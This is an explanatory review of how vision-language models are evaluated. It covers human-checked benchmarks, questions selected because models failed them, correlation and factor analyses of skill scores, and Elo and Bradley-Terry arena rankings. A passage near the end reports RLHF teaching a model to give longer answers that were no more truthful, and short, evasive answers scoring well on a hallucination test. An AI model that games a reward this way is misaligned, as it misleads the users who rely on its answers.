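
### Two other ways to establish that people find a question easy

*HumanSightBench*, from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, has 2,876 questions covering seven categories and 21 narrower abilities. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests the inferences people make from a scene beyond what it plainly shows, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The three projects differ in both the content of their questions and how those questions were selected.

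| | *Humanity's First Exam* | *HumanSightBench* | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 544, of which 316 have images | 2,876, all with images | 522, of which 288 use images and 234 use video |
| Human check | At least three of four raters correct on each seed | Three reviewers correct within 60 seconds | Three rounds of review, all in agreement |
| Human accuracy | 90.8% | None reported | 93.1% |
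| Selection by model failure | One error by any of five models in four tries each | Yes, but models and threshold not stated | Not among the stated criteria |
| Best result | 97.8% on one try; 92.4% of families every time | 65.6% at least once in three tries | 53.6% on one try |

Reviewers for *HumanSightBench* answered the same questions as the models, without seeing the models' answers. They could zoom in on the picture but not edit it. If they disagreed because of the wording or unclear visual evidence, the question went back for revision or was dropped. If one reviewer had made a mistake, the question could stay after another independent check. The researchers also removed questions that could be answered without the image.

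GPT-6 Astra had the best score, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries. It got the other 34.4% wrong all three times. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. In an earlier round of tests with eight models, 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any model on any try.

Probably not all of these questions are easy for people. One example asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To finish within the 60-second limit, a person would have to count nearly two rings a second, even without allowing time to compare colours. The models answered badly, with counts ranging from 16 to 171, but many people would probably miss the exact number too. Some models also received resized images, while the reviewers could zoom in on the originals.

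The human evidence for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is stronger because twenty people answered its questions under the same free-answer conditions as the models. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of review reduced them to 522, mostly by removing those that tested only perception or had debatable answers. This selection favours people because it removed tasks on which reviewers disagreed. But people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, and the selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

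GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the image or video. It solved only four of the 522 tasks on all three of these attempts, so most of that score was probably lucky guessing.

Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 failed answers to perception, 41% to inferences about things not shown, and 5% to faulty reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. This fits the earlier audit of MMStar, in which models often chose the same wrong option.

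Part of the gap depends on whether the models can use tools to inspect the image repeatedly. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% with these tools, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%. The models missed fewer details with the tools but judged depth hardly any better, because enlarging a flat picture doesn't reveal how far away things are.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

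A test built from known failures can make a model look much worse than it is in ordinary use. Suppose a model misses 20 of 10,000 everyday questions, an error rate of 0.2%. If researchers build a test from those 20 questions, the same model may score close to zero on it.

Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert questions, shows how strong this kind of selection can be. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports that its creators tried 70,000 questions on leading models and continued with the 13,000 that proved too difficult. A University of Sydney article (2026) says this procedure is why the first results looked so different from those on other benchmarks.

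The filter in Google DeepMind's exam was much milder, because one error among 20 answers was enough to keep a seed. A question that all five models had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try would still pass the filter 46% of the time. Some seeds may have been kept because the weakest model on the panel made a single error. That fits with the leading models' scores of 96–98% on single tries, which hardly exaggerate their weaknesses. The best models scored higher than the human raters' 90.8%, although the raters' figure may cover only the seeds.

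Kelly and colleagues answer the broader objection by saying that they set out to find simple problems that a model can't be trusted to solve every time, whereas most benchmarks are designed to find the hardest problems it can solve. Someone who automates a task needs to know about failures on simple problems even if they are rare, and an average over ordinary questions could easily hide them.

This is a good reason to collect the failures, but not to read the scores as error rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% doesn't mean that it gets 7.6% of simple tasks wrong. The selected questions also may not be the ones that matter most, because requiring failures to look absurd favours mistakes that people share online over duller ones that could do more harm, such as misreading a dose on a medicine label.

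Su and colleagues say more explicitly that their scores describe the questions they kept and don't estimate how common errors are in everyday use. They also acknowledge that they can't tell how the screening affected the rankings, because they don't identify the models used for it.

This objection applies less to *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Its reviewers judged questions by whether they were clear, needed inference and had an agreed answer, so a stated rule that models had to fail the questions can't explain its low scores. However, its creators did choose a subject in which they expected models to be weak.

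### Missing skills and inconsistent skills

Repeated tries can show whether a model's low score for a skill comes from questions it never solves or questions it solves only some of the time. For example, two models could both score 70% on counting, one because it always fails the same 30% of questions and the other because it fails each question about 30% of the time.

| | Model A: always solves the same 70% of questions | Model B: has a 70% chance on every question |
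|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Right at least once in three tries | 70% | 97% |
| Right on all three tries | 70% | 34% |
| Right by majority vote of three tries | 70% | 78% |

Asking model B three times and taking the most common answer raises its accuracy, but this doesn't help model A, which needs better training or a different way to process the image. Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to model B than GPT-6 Astra is. On the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* that no model solved on any try, the models fail in the same way as model A, and voting between models wouldn't fix that either.

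Scoring the parts of a skill separately can also change the conclusion about what a model does badly. Every model scored lowest on grounding out of the seven categories in *HumanSightBench*, but 131 of the 164 grounding questions are about counting. GPT-6 Astra scored 31.7% on grounding overall, 27.5% on the counting questions and 48.5% on the rest. A developer who relied on the category name might try to improve how the model locates objects, when most of the lost marks came from counting them.

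These tests are too small to provide reliable scores for every skill they cover. *Humanity's First Exam* has two families for causal reasoning and three for arithmetic, so failing one family lowers the strict score by 50 points in causal reasoning and 33 in arithmetic. Three of the abilities in *HumanSightBench* have only ten questions each. Developers could apply the repeated scoring to the larger capability suites, but this would take several times as much computation as a single run. CircularEval only rotates the answer options, so it doesn't test whether a model can give the same free-form answer twice, or still count the mugs correctly when someone rearranges them.

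## Statistical studies of whether skill scores measure separate skills

A capability suite may report 20 scores for each model, but if the same models come first, second and third on all 20, the separate scores add little information beyond the average. Researchers call this redundancy and look for it in tables of many models' scores on many skills.

### Rank correlation in a small table

The table below shows the *MMGist* results of Yuan and colleagues for five models on three skills and adds each model's rank among the five.

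| Model | Visual perception | Spatial understanding | Expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 (1st) | 79.7 (1st) | 70.2 (1st) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 65.4 (2nd) | 74.8 (2nd) | 53.8 (4th) |
| GPT-5 | 58.5 (3rd) | 63.6 (4th) | 60.9 (2nd) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.6 (4th) | 73.5 (3rd) | 32.7 (5th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.2 (5th) | 58.2 (5th) | 54.9 (3rd) |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two columns by their ranks:

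$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. On perception and spatial understanding, only GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-9B change places, by one rank each. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.5 for perception and knowledge, and 0.2 for spatial understanding and knowledge. Among these five models, either of the two visual scores would do for a ranking, but the knowledge score puts the models in a different order.

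The correlation between skill scores depends heavily on which models are included. Across all 27 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, the correlation between spatial understanding and knowledge is 0.80, but across the ten models with the highest averages it is 0.42. The full list ranges from small models that do badly at everything to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leads in both skills, and across such a wide range almost any two scores rise together.

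### Overlap between the skills in MMBench

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, applied this method to published results for more than 100 vision-language models. They defined the redundancy of a skill as its average correlation with all the other skills in the suite:

$$\rho(X_i) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \text{CORR}(R_i, R_j)$$

where m is the number of skills and $R_i$ is the ranking of the models on skill i. In the small table above, perception has a redundancy of 0.70, spatial understanding 0.55 and knowledge 0.35. For *MMBench*, they calculated these figures separately for the 50 models with the best overall scores and the 50 with the worst.

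Among the top 50 models, scores for "image emotion" and "social relation" were strongly correlated. Scores for "structuralized image-text understanding", which covers charts and tables, also correlated strongly with scores for several other skills, including reading text and spatial relationships. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that interpreting a chart draws on all of those abilities. That is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if developers who train on many charts also tend to train on text and spatial questions.

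Celebrity recognition overlapped least with the other skills, which the researchers attribute to its dependence on knowledge rather than perception. Refusals to identify people, such as GPT-4V's, may also contribute, because they lower the celebrity score without affecting the others. This can make the score look independent even if it does not measure a separate ability.

Among the bottom 50 models, nearly every skill was much more redundant, and most pairs of skills had a correlation above 0.6. *SEED-Bench* and AI2D showed the same pattern. According to Zhang and colleagues, weak models are poor at everything, and all their scores rise together as their basic abilities improve. Strong models already have the basics, so harder questions reveal differences between them. They therefore advise against including uniformly weak models when testing whether skills overlap.

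Random error could also produce much of this pattern. Suppose two skill scores measure the same ability, each with 125 questions. If strong models average 80%, chance moves each score by about 3.6 points. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 4 points, the two scores will correlate at about 0.56. If weak models average 50% and their abilities have a standard deviation of 12 points, chance moves each score by about 4.5 points, but the two scores will correlate at about 0.88. The skill scores look more independent among the strong models, although they measure a single ability in both groups. Splitting each skill's questions into two halves would help distinguish these explanations. If two halves of the *same* skill agree no better than two different skills do, the apparent independence comes from random error.

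A low correlation can also come from questions that don't belong in a category. Zhang and colleagues compared four mathematics benchmarks using 37 models and found that MathVista agreed least with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were about things other than mathematics, such as general photographs or scientific figures. Once they removed the general questions, MathVista's ranking of the models came much closer to the other three, so the original low correlation was not a sign that MathVista tests a special kind of mathematics.

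The study also measured redundancy between questions. For most of 18 benchmarks, a random half of the questions gave almost exactly the same ranking of models as the full set. But predicting the models' scores closely required more than 90% of the questions. A developer who wants to know how well a model does at each skill may therefore need many more questions than a ranking requires.

### The 2024 factor analysis

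Correlations compare skills two at a time. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for all the correlations together. It treats each score as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lambda_{j1}f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2}f_{i2} + \dots + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_{i1}$ is how much of the first factor model i has, $\lambda_{j1}$ is how strongly test j depends on that factor (its loading), and $e_{ij}$ is the part the factors don't explain. In the five-model table, perception and spatial understanding would probably load on one factor and knowledge on another. Researchers name the factors afterwards by looking at which tests load on each, so a name like "reasoning" is an interpretation.

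Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, used factor analysis to identify skills from the data rather than listing them by intuition. They fine-tuned four models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl) separately on each of 23 tasks, then tested every resulting copy and the original models on 29 tasks, which produced 2,784 measurements. This design treats two test tasks as similar if the same training helps or harms both.

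The captioning and question-answering tasks were so highly correlated that most of them loaded on a single factor, which the researchers took to be a general ability to relate images and text. They subtracted its influence and analysed what was left. Two standard tests for the number of factors both suggested six:

- Factor 1 grouped the captioning tasks.
- Factors 2 and 3 separated questions with free answers from the same kinds of question in multiple-choice form.
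- Factors 4 and 5 separated reading text in an image from questions that need several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge.
- Factor 6 grouped spatial reasoning tasks.

Two of the six therefore reflect the answer format. The captioning factor may partly reflect it too, since captions are longer than most answers. Answer length had a strong effect throughout. Tiong and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 means fine-tuning made no difference and 1 means it helped as much as the best training task. Copies fine-tuned on tasks with answers of one to three words averaged −0.03 on other tasks of that length, but −0.85 on tasks with answers of more than 40 words. The analysis also found no factor for humour, although two of the tasks used cartoons from *The New Yorker*. In one the model chose the best caption and in the other it explained the joke, and this difference in format hid whatever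 the tasks had in common.

The researchers analysed the free-answer and multiple-choice tasks separately and found similar factors in both sets for outside knowledge, reading text, and general or spatial questions. This is some of the study's best evidence that the skills are not just products of the answer format.

It is less clear whether the factors hold for other models. Tiong and colleagues fitted them to three of the four models at a time and tried to reconstruct the results of the model left out. The error was 14.2 for MiniGPT-4 and 16.3 for mPLUG-Owl, but 63.0 for LLaVA and 85.6 for BLIP-2. Leaving BLIP-2 out of the fitting cut LLaVA's error to 25.2. They call the method robust because the three weaker models resemble one another. But BLIP-2 was by far the strongest of the four, so factors that failed to reconstruct its results well are a poor guide to today's models.

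### Ability with and without the picture

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, works with individual questions instead of total scores. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and estimates all of them from the record of right and wrong answers. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

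A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for a question with a discrimination of 2. The method accounts for the difficulty of each question, so it can compare models that answered different sets of questions.

A single ability can't show whether a model used the image. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* splits it into parts by presenting each question in four ways: with image and text, with the image only, with the text only, and with neither. The ability that a model brings to a question is then

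$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + s_{\text{image}}\,\theta_{\text{image}} + s_{\text{text}}\,\theta_{\text{text}} + s_{\text{image}}s_{\text{text}}\,\theta_{\text{joint}}$$

where each s is 1 if that input is present and 0 if it isn't. The joint part counts only when the model has both. The researchers divide difficulty and discrimination in the same way, so they can also pick out questions that need the picture and the text together.

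They fitted the method to 24 models on MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench. The best model on MMMU had a high joint ability, while the second and third relied mostly on text. Their total scores alone would not have shown this difference. On MathVista, most models had a high textual ability and a moderate visual one, which fits the evidence that many visual benchmarks reward knowledge and reading.

The researchers' own checks make the split into four parts less convincing. When they hid some of the answers and predicted them, ordinary item response theory with one ability did about as well as the four-part version. The parts may still describe something real, but they added little to prediction.

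In the other check, nine crowdworkers answered 200 questions from each benchmark, with both inputs and with each one alone. If the method had found questions that inherently need both inputs, people's accuracy should have dropped most on those same questions when one input was removed. The rank correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The MMMU and MathVista results are hard to interpret because the workers got only 41% and 23% of those questions right even with both inputs, and people who can't answer a question with the picture lose little without it. On SEED-Bench, where they scored 62%, the agreement was still weak. The joint part seems to reflect how much these models need both inputs, which may differ from how much people do.

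### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, reduce the whole matter of overlap to one number. The calculation finds the independent directions in which the models' scores vary and the share of the total variation, $p_i$, that lies in each. Effective dimensionality is

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

ED is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 5 if it is spread evenly over five. A split of 80% and 20% between two directions gives an ED of 1.5. The three skills in the five-model table have an ED of about 1.7, calculated from their rank correlations.

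Their main case is text-only. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard reports six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 language models, and these scores have an ED of 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. The number of categories a benchmark names was a poor guide to its ED. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, from biology to economics, have an ED of 1.1. BigCodeBench, which tests only programming, has an ED of 29, though only eight or nine of its directions exceed what chance would produce, and only two or three reappear reliably in different halves of the models.

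Only one of the 22 benchmarks in the study's atlas includes images: SWE-bench Multimodal, which tests software repair. Its ED is 2.0, but that figure is based on 12 models, too few to support a conclusion about vision-language models in general.

The formula can still be applied to visual skills. If every pair of *MMBench*'s 20 skills had a correlation of 0.6, the level that most pairs exceeded among the weakest models, ED would be about 2.6. One shared direction would hold 62% of the variation, and the other 38% would be spread over 19 more. ED squares each direction's share, so those 19 small shares barely affect it. A developer interested in one skill might still care about that 38%, provided that it isn't noise. Sha and Zhao recommend ED as a quick screen for redundancy, not as a count of abilities.

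They also prove a limit on averages. If two scores have a correlation of ρ, no positively weighted average of them can correlate with both at more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

In the small table, perception and spatial understanding have a correlation of 0.9, so a single score can have a correlation of up to 0.97 with both, and averaging them loses almost no information. Spatial understanding and knowledge have a correlation of 0.2, which lowers that limit to 0.77. Separate scores are most useful when the correlation is low.

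Sha and Zhao's results suggest that weak models don't always make scores more redundant. On the text leaderboard, ED was 2.65 for the weakest models, fell to 1.40 for upper-middle models, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. The weakest language models may score so close to chance on hard tests that noise scrambles their rankings. Whatever the reason, a finding about overlap in one group of models may not apply to another.

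### Shared skill, size or training

Two scores can rise together across models even if they test different skills, because larger models tend to do better at most things. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together in a school with pupils of all ages because both increase with age, although they are separate traits.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how much model size contributes to the correlation between task scores. Across 4,395 language models, scores on the 19 text tasks in BBH had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that the number of parameters predicts. Size therefore explains some of the overlap but not most of it. The rest could still come from training, since models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts and kinds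 of data. Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in earlier analyses of language models was largely a stand-in for size.

That can't be the whole explanation for the dominant factor that Tiong and colleagues found. They mostly compared copies of one model, all the same size, and scores on the tasks still rose and fell together. The copies differed only in their training, so the factor shows that the same fine-tuning tends to help or harm many tasks at once. Answer length could account for some of this effect.

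Changing the mix of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. Over the full text leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64, and among the models in that subset with 14 to 35 billion parameters it was −0.68. Comparing small models with large ones would therefore suggest that the two tests measure a common ability, even though models of similar size show a trade-off between them.

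In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used a formula like that of item response theory to predict its scores on 38 benchmarks, most of which don't involve images. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

The exceptions grouped by company. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the pattern was roughly reversed. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Even if a single number predicts most scores well, a buyer who relies on it to choose a model for working with pictures could choose badly.

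### Uneven profiles and harder questions

The skill profiles in *MMGist* are weaker evidence for separate skills than they first appear. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.3 on diagrams and text reading but only 40.4 on visual logic, yet it ranked first of the 27 models on both. Across all 27, the two scores have a rank correlation of about 0.87, so a model that reads diagrams well will usually also do relatively well on visual logic.

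Most of the 42-point gap comes from the harder questions in visual logic, where the average over all the models is 34 points lower. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low scores to a reasoning bottleneck that better recognition won't remove. Their analysis of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors across the whole suite gives this some independent support. The model perceived the picture correctly but reasoned badly in 41.5% of the errors, and misperceived something in 22.8%. But the analysis covers a single model and all seven skills, so it doesn't show why models in general fail the logic questions.

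Comparing two models on the same questions controls for question difficulty. Ovis2-8B, a small open model, and GPT-5-Mini score almost the same on diagrams and text, at 54.5 and 54.4. But GPT-5-Mini scores 24.4 on visual logic and 49.2 on expert knowledge, while Ovis2-8B scores 12.3 and 21.4. A high correlation across 27 models is consistent with many pairs like this one.

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* reports a sharper division in *DatBench*, based on 26 small models. Scores on charts, mathematics and general questions formed one cluster, with a correlation of 0.90 between charts and general questions. Text reading, spatial reasoning and diagrams formed another. Several correlations were negative, including −0.29 between grounding and document understanding and −0.19 between mathematics and spatial reasoning. The researchers take these as signs of a conflict between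 reasoning and perception in current training.

The evidence is stronger for the clusters than for the conflict. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.29 runs from about −0.61 to 0.11, so the true correlation could well be zero, and the correlation of −0.19 is weaker still. Many of the models also come from a few families, so there are fewer than 26 independent cases.

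Individual profiles do show the contrast. R-4B had the best mathematics score of all the models, 43.4%, and the worst spatial score, 11.4%. GLM-4.1V-9B had the best spatial score, 36.8%, but scored only 17.4% on mathematics. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning may have harmed R-4B's spatial ability, but the two models differ in many other ways. Qwen3-VL-4B did well at reading documents, reading text in scenes and reasoning, so a model of that size can do all three well.

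A comparison of models that reason at length with their standard counterparts comes closer to testing whether the scores measure separate skills. Relative to the standard versions, the reasoning models scored about 37% higher on mathematics and 11% higher on charts, but 54% lower on text reading and 48% lower on document understanding. Their wrong answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, nearly three times as many as their right ones, and the researchers saw models reasoning in loops on perceptual tasks they couldn't solve.

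That penalty may come more from unfinished replies than from errors in perceiving the images. The tests cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens, so a model stuck in a loop might never have given an answer. The paired models were also trained differently, which makes it hard to attribute the penalty to the extra reasoning alone.

Yuan and colleagues found no such penalty when they raised the reasoning effort of larger models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Scores rose from 64.3 to 66.2 on diagrams and text, and from 64.6 to 66.6 on spatial understanding. These gains were about as small as the gain in visual perception and far smaller than the gain in science and mathematics. Each model's size and training stayed the same, as did the questions, so none of these can explain why science and mathematics gained so much more. This makes the experiment better evidence of separate skills than a correlation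 across different models.

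## Human preferences and expert criteria as measures

A correct answer about a picture can still be of little use to the person who asked. Someone who photographs a medicine label and asks what the medicine is may also need the dose, or a warning that part of the label is out of focus. A benchmark whose reference answer is only the drug's name gives full marks for the name alone. Researchers use "alignment" for the broader question of whether people find a model's answers useful, complete, honest and safe.

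In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators score answers on helpfulness, faithfulness and ethical considerations. An answer is helpful if it is relevant to what the user wanted, and faithful if it describes the picture accurately. Ethical considerations include safety, privacy and fairness. Many other projects leave the qualities undefined and ask people which of two answers they prefer. Some projects have experts write down what a good answer must contain.

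### How votes become a ranking

Websites called arenas collect preferences from the public. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an arena that gathered 8,076 votes in 102 days. Visitors upload a picture and chat about it with two models, usually without knowing which ones. They then vote for one of the answers, call it a tie, or mark both as bad.

Arenas convert these votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the Elo system, the chance that model i beats model j is

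$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are their ratings. Suppose model A has a rating of 1,100 and model B has 1,000. The formula gives A a 64% chance of winning. After the vote, A's rating changes by K times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and 0.64. If K is 32, A gains 11.5 points for a win, loses 4.5 for a tie and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

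Ratings updated in this way depend on the order of the votes, so arenas usually fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 votes, B beats C in 75 of 100, and A and C never meet. Those 3-to-1 odds correspond to a gap of 191 points, so if C's rating is 1,000, B's is 1,191 and A's is 1,382. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 90% of votes.

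Ranking models by a single score assumes that one number per model is enough to predict how often one will beat another. On the WildVision leaderboard, GPT-4o had 1,235 points and GPT-4V had 1,132, which implies that GPT-4o should win 64% of the contests between them, but it won 77%. GPT-4o had taken part in only 434 contests, so chance may explain some of the difference, but a ranking can also hide that one model does especially well against another.

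The ratings also only compare models with each other, so a model could lead a ranking even if most people found its answers poor. Voters marked both answers as bad in 16% of the WildVision votes. In *VisionArena* (2024), Chou, Dunlap and colleagues analysed 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a larger site that also ranks text-only models. Voters chose "both bad" in 11% of votes on requests to describe an image and 31% of votes on homework problems.

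Public votes in VisionArena agreed fairly well with expert votes. Four doctoral students judged 516 of the contests, and the ranking from their votes had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from public votes. On a set of 100 contests, users and experts chose the same answer 72% of the time when ties were left out, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. But the experts also voted by preference, so their agreement with the public doesn't show that the winning answers were correct.

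### Preference rankings compared with accuracy

The WildVision leaderboard also lists MMMU accuracy for 19 of its models. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.81, so models that score higher on MMMU also tend to win more votes. Much of this correlation comes from the wide range of scores. Among the eleven models that scored between 30.6% and 38.2% on MMMU, the correlation is only 0.22. CogVLM had the second-lowest MMMU score of the 19 but the eighth-highest WildVision rating.

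Some of the disagreement is noise, since a difference of one or two points on MMMU can easily be due to chance. Even so, a developer choosing between two similar models learns little about users' preferences from their MMMU scores. Lu and colleagues argue that models that had nearly caught up with GPT-4V on fixed benchmarks often remained further behind in everyday use.

Of the established benchmarks compared, *MM-Vet* agreed most closely with the votes, ahead of MMMU and MMStar. *MM-Vet* uses free-form answers graded by GPT-4, while the other two are mostly or entirely multiple choice. The answer format may be part of the reason, though the benchmarks also differ in subject matter.

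Whether accuracy predicts preference also depends on whose preference it is. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compared text-only models' benchmark scores with the preferences of four automatic judges. The average correlation was about 0.3 for one judge in every model-size range, but negative for another. The paper's remedy is to adjust the benchmark scores to fit a chosen set of preferences, so someone has to decide whose preferences to use.

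### Training for accuracy and training for preference

Changing one model's training gives better evidence than comparing models that differ in many ways. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, improved an early model, LLaVA, in two steps. They first added training examples that people had written or labelled, including yes/no questions from VQAv2 and multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the original model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

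The table gives accuracy on *MMBench* and scores on LLaVA-Bench, a set of conversational questions. GPT-4 rates each LLaVA-Bench answer, and the score is that rating as a percentage of the rating it gives to answers from a text-only GPT-4.

| Model | *MMBench* | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 38.7 | 81.0 |
| With better training examples | 52.1 | 86.3 |
| With RLHF as well | 51.4 | 94.1 |
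| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 47.5 | 84.9 |
| With better training examples | 57.5 | 85.2 |
| With RLHF as well | 60.1 | 95.6 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that better examples greatly improve capability scores but do little for alignment with people. That fits the larger model, which gained 10 points on *MMBench* and only 0.3 on LLaVA-Bench. It fits the smaller model less well, since that model gained 5.3 points on LLaVA-Bench. LLaVA-Bench answers are also scored by GPT-4 rather than by users, although the researchers chose the benchmark because it agrees well with human preferences.

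Adding only the A-OKVQA questions had a larger effect, raising the smaller model's *MMBench* score by 9.8 points but lowering its LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to 34.7. Training on a single answer format probably led the model to use that format even when people wanted a conversation. A developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

Chou and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters on 100,000 conversations from their arena and compared it with Meta's own chat version of the same model. Their version scored higher on WildVision-Bench, a test of preference graded by a model judge (56.9 to 47.2), but was less accurate on MMMU (43.0 to 50.7). It also scored well above a version trained on LLaVA's older examples, which got 10.4 on WildVision-Bench and 27.9 on MMMU. Better training data can therefore raise both preference and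 accuracy, but the model people would prefer isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on preferences can improve a model in every area. They collected more than 120,000 comparisons of answers to about 30,000 questions and tested models trained on them on 27 benchmarks, including tests of perception, reasoning, conversation and safety. LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved by 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety.

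Unlike voters in an arena, their annotators scored faithfulness to the picture separately, gave reasons for their rankings, and spent more than eight minutes on average on a question that called for a long answer. If all the answers were equally poor, they wrote a correct one for the model to learn from. These practices may be why training on the resulting preferences didn't reduce accuracy.

### Length, style and unchecked answers

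A common objection to preference votes is that people reward long or attractively formatted answers. Chou and colleagues tested this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, z is the normalised difference in length between their answers, and γ is how strongly length is associated with winning. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one unit of z wins 57% of votes overall, 55% for homework problems and 61% for image descriptions. Formatting such as headings and lists mattered much less than length.

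Rankings changed when the researchers subtracted these effects. InternVL2, the highest-rated open model, and Reka Flash fell in most categories. Both usually gave longer answers than comparable models. Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose. The changes were largest for image descriptions and humour, and for Vietnamese conversations, which had fewer votes. Most leading models can describe an ordinary photograph adequately, so voters may have little besides style to help them choose.

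This adjustment can remove too much, because a longer answer may win by containing more of what the user wanted, and the formula can't separate useful detail from padding. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that long, well-formatted answers aren't necessarily bad. Publishing both rankings lets a developer check how much a model's position depends on style, but neither ranking is correct for every purpose.

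Voters may also choose an answer without checking it against the picture. One user asked which line on a transit map connects two stations, and three leading models named three different lines, all wrong. A voter has to trace the lines to judge such answers, and a user who could easily do that might not have asked. The researchers found cases like this by searching for questions where users had marked both answers as bad, so at least some voters do check. The votes don't show how many others chose a confident but wrong answer.

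Sun and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used a reward model instead of voters. Ordinary RLHF raised the smaller LLaVA model's score on LLaVA-Bench from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on MMHal-Bench, a test for invented details, stayed at 1.8. The model had learned to write longer answers that were no more truthful. The researchers then gave the reward model image captions and other factual information, and penalised long answers and wrong choices. The MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1 and the LLaVA-Bench score to 94.1.

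Even their example of a more helpful answer contains a doubtful detail. The question asks where a photograph was taken, and the reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The model trained with RLHF answers George Bush Intercontinental Airport and adds that the sign gives the airport's name. But the quoted words name only the city, and Houston has a second large airport. A voter could easily prefer the RLHF model's answer because it is more specific.

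Tests that penalise invented details have the opposite weakness. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench because such answers contain few false claims. They recommend using it with LLaVA-Bench, which rewards helpfulness.

The people who vote may also have different needs from the people a developer wants to serve. VisionArena's users probably work mainly in science and technology, and many of their questions involve homework, diagrams or reading text. Chou and colleagues list medicine and visual assistance among the uses that their data underrepresents, so a high rating on VisionArena is weak evidence that a model would help a blind person read a medicine label. Chou and colleagues also say that the benchmark measures preference rather than factual accuracy, and they recommend using it alongside tests with objectively correct answers.

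### Model judges in place of voters

A new model needs days or weeks to collect enough votes, so both arena projects also built automatic versions. WildVision-Bench has 500 questions from its arena's users. GPT-4o compares each model's answers with those of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the resulting ranking correlates at 0.94 with the arena's ratings. VisionArena-Bench also has 500 questions and uses GPT-4o as the judge, but it compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

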